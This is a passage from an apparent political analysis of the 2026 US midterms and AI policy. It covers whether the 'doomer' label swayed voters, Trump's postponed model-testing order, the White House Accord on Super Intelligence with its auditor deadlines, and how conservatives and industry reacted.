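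These votes are weak evidence of whether the label "doomer" worked, because people can oppose a data center without fearing superintelligence. According to Reason, opponents worry mainly about the price of electricity. But David Sacks did count opposition to data centers as "pessimism", and the local results suggest that this label persuaded hardly anyone to accept a data center nearby.

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters, mostly because their questions differed. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a New York Times/Siena poll shortly before the election, fewer than 0.5 percent named either as the most important issue, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll 3 percent called AI the country's most important problem. A voter can call many issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. Hiscott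 and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that even in exit polling, more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

Many people also voted against their own view of data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having one built in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult districts were more likely to run such ads.

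To tell whether the "doomer" label affected the election, we would need to compare similar races in which opponents of AI rules used it in some and not in others. Nobody has made that comparison, and it might not be possible because so few campaigns seem to have relied on the label. The label is still in use, though. Politico appears to have headlined one of the articles Gage cites with the claim that the AI doomers had won 2026.

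### The order that Trump postponed

Opponents of AI safety measures had their clearest success of the year through a presidential decision, not an election. In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump postponed the order indefinitely on May 21, when executives were already on their way to the signing ceremony.

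Kahn reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called Trump to argue against the order. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Reagan made the same foot-in-the-door argument against Medicare. Trump's public explanation was that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

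None of these reported arguments depended on the word "doomer". Labels may have helped create the mood in which Trump took the calls, but access to the president is enough to explain the outcome. The AMA had used voters to press Congress against reform, but in May the outside pressure was in favor of testing. That week more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release.

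### The accord on "Super Intelligence"

Four months later Trump accepted some of what he had resisted. On September 14, he called the danger of AI a hoax, and *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) described him as dismissing concerns about AI as fearmongering. On September 29, he and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

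The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence." The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order told federal agencies to use the term but didn't change the legal definition of AI. Most people in the field use "superintelligence" only for a future AI far more capable than any human. Bernie Sanders wants to ban that kind of AI, but in the government's vocabulary his proposal now sounds like a ban on every chatbot. The new name could also backfire on the administration by reminding people of the machines that safety campaigners warn about. Nobody seems to have tested either effect.

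The accord now includes deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

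Outside audits are also a central part of the FRONTIER Act, so a Republican administration has now endorsed one of AI safety campaigners' main demands. This could weaken the label "doomer", because a Republican who calls audits doomerism now has to explain why Trump arranged some. Trump's purchases of company shares similarly made it awkward to call public ownership socialism. The accord also makes the party cue less clear, since both parties' leaders now support some kind of outside check.

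There is a good case, though, that the administration has only renamed the policy. Trump can adopt the safety campaigners' proposal and still treat them as hysterical by saying that sensible management of a great American technology has nothing to do with their fears. But the content also changed. A company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no legal penalty, while under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model.

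The closest precedent in health care is probably the Kerr-Mills Act of 1960, the milder law that Reagan cited as proof that nothing more was necessary. Opponents of a binding AI law could use the accord in the same way. Kerr-Mills delayed the stronger program by five years at most, and in passing it Congress conceded that the federal government should help pay for old people's care. The accord contains a similar concession about outside audits.

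The next bill will help show which account is right. If critics call it doomerism to make the accord's own audits compulsory, the accord has changed the name of the policy without weakening the label. If they argue instead about cost, preemption or who appoints the auditors, the label has become less useful to them.

### Conservatives after the election

Conservatives and libertarians drew different lessons from the defeat. Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, wants to put the accord into law. He argues that Republicans lost ground on AI safety and could win the issue back by 2028 (Spicer 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). He treats safety as something voters want and his party failed to offer, a position that is hard to reconcile with calling its supporters doomers.

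The libertarian Cato Institute took a middle position. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) warned against "heavy-handed" regulation but saw a chance for a light-touch law that would address the core concerns and that Trump would not veto.

Others kept using the older language. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Adam Thierer complained of a growing "patchwork of fear-based red tape" in the states. With that phrase he both attacked the temperament of the rules' supporters and suggested that the rules were pointless. Reason called the revolt against data centers a "moral panic", though it conceded that voters had punished Trump's party for disagreeing with them. So the election did not discredit this kind of label among the people who already used it.

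The industry has been more careful. Gold (2026) found in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that, a month before the vote, industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it will return in 2028.

Forecasts for legislation differ just as widely. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act within months, while Thierer expects investigations and subpoenas but no comprehensive law. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. A binding law therefore probably needs Trump's signature, and he might find it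 easier to sign a bill named after his accord.
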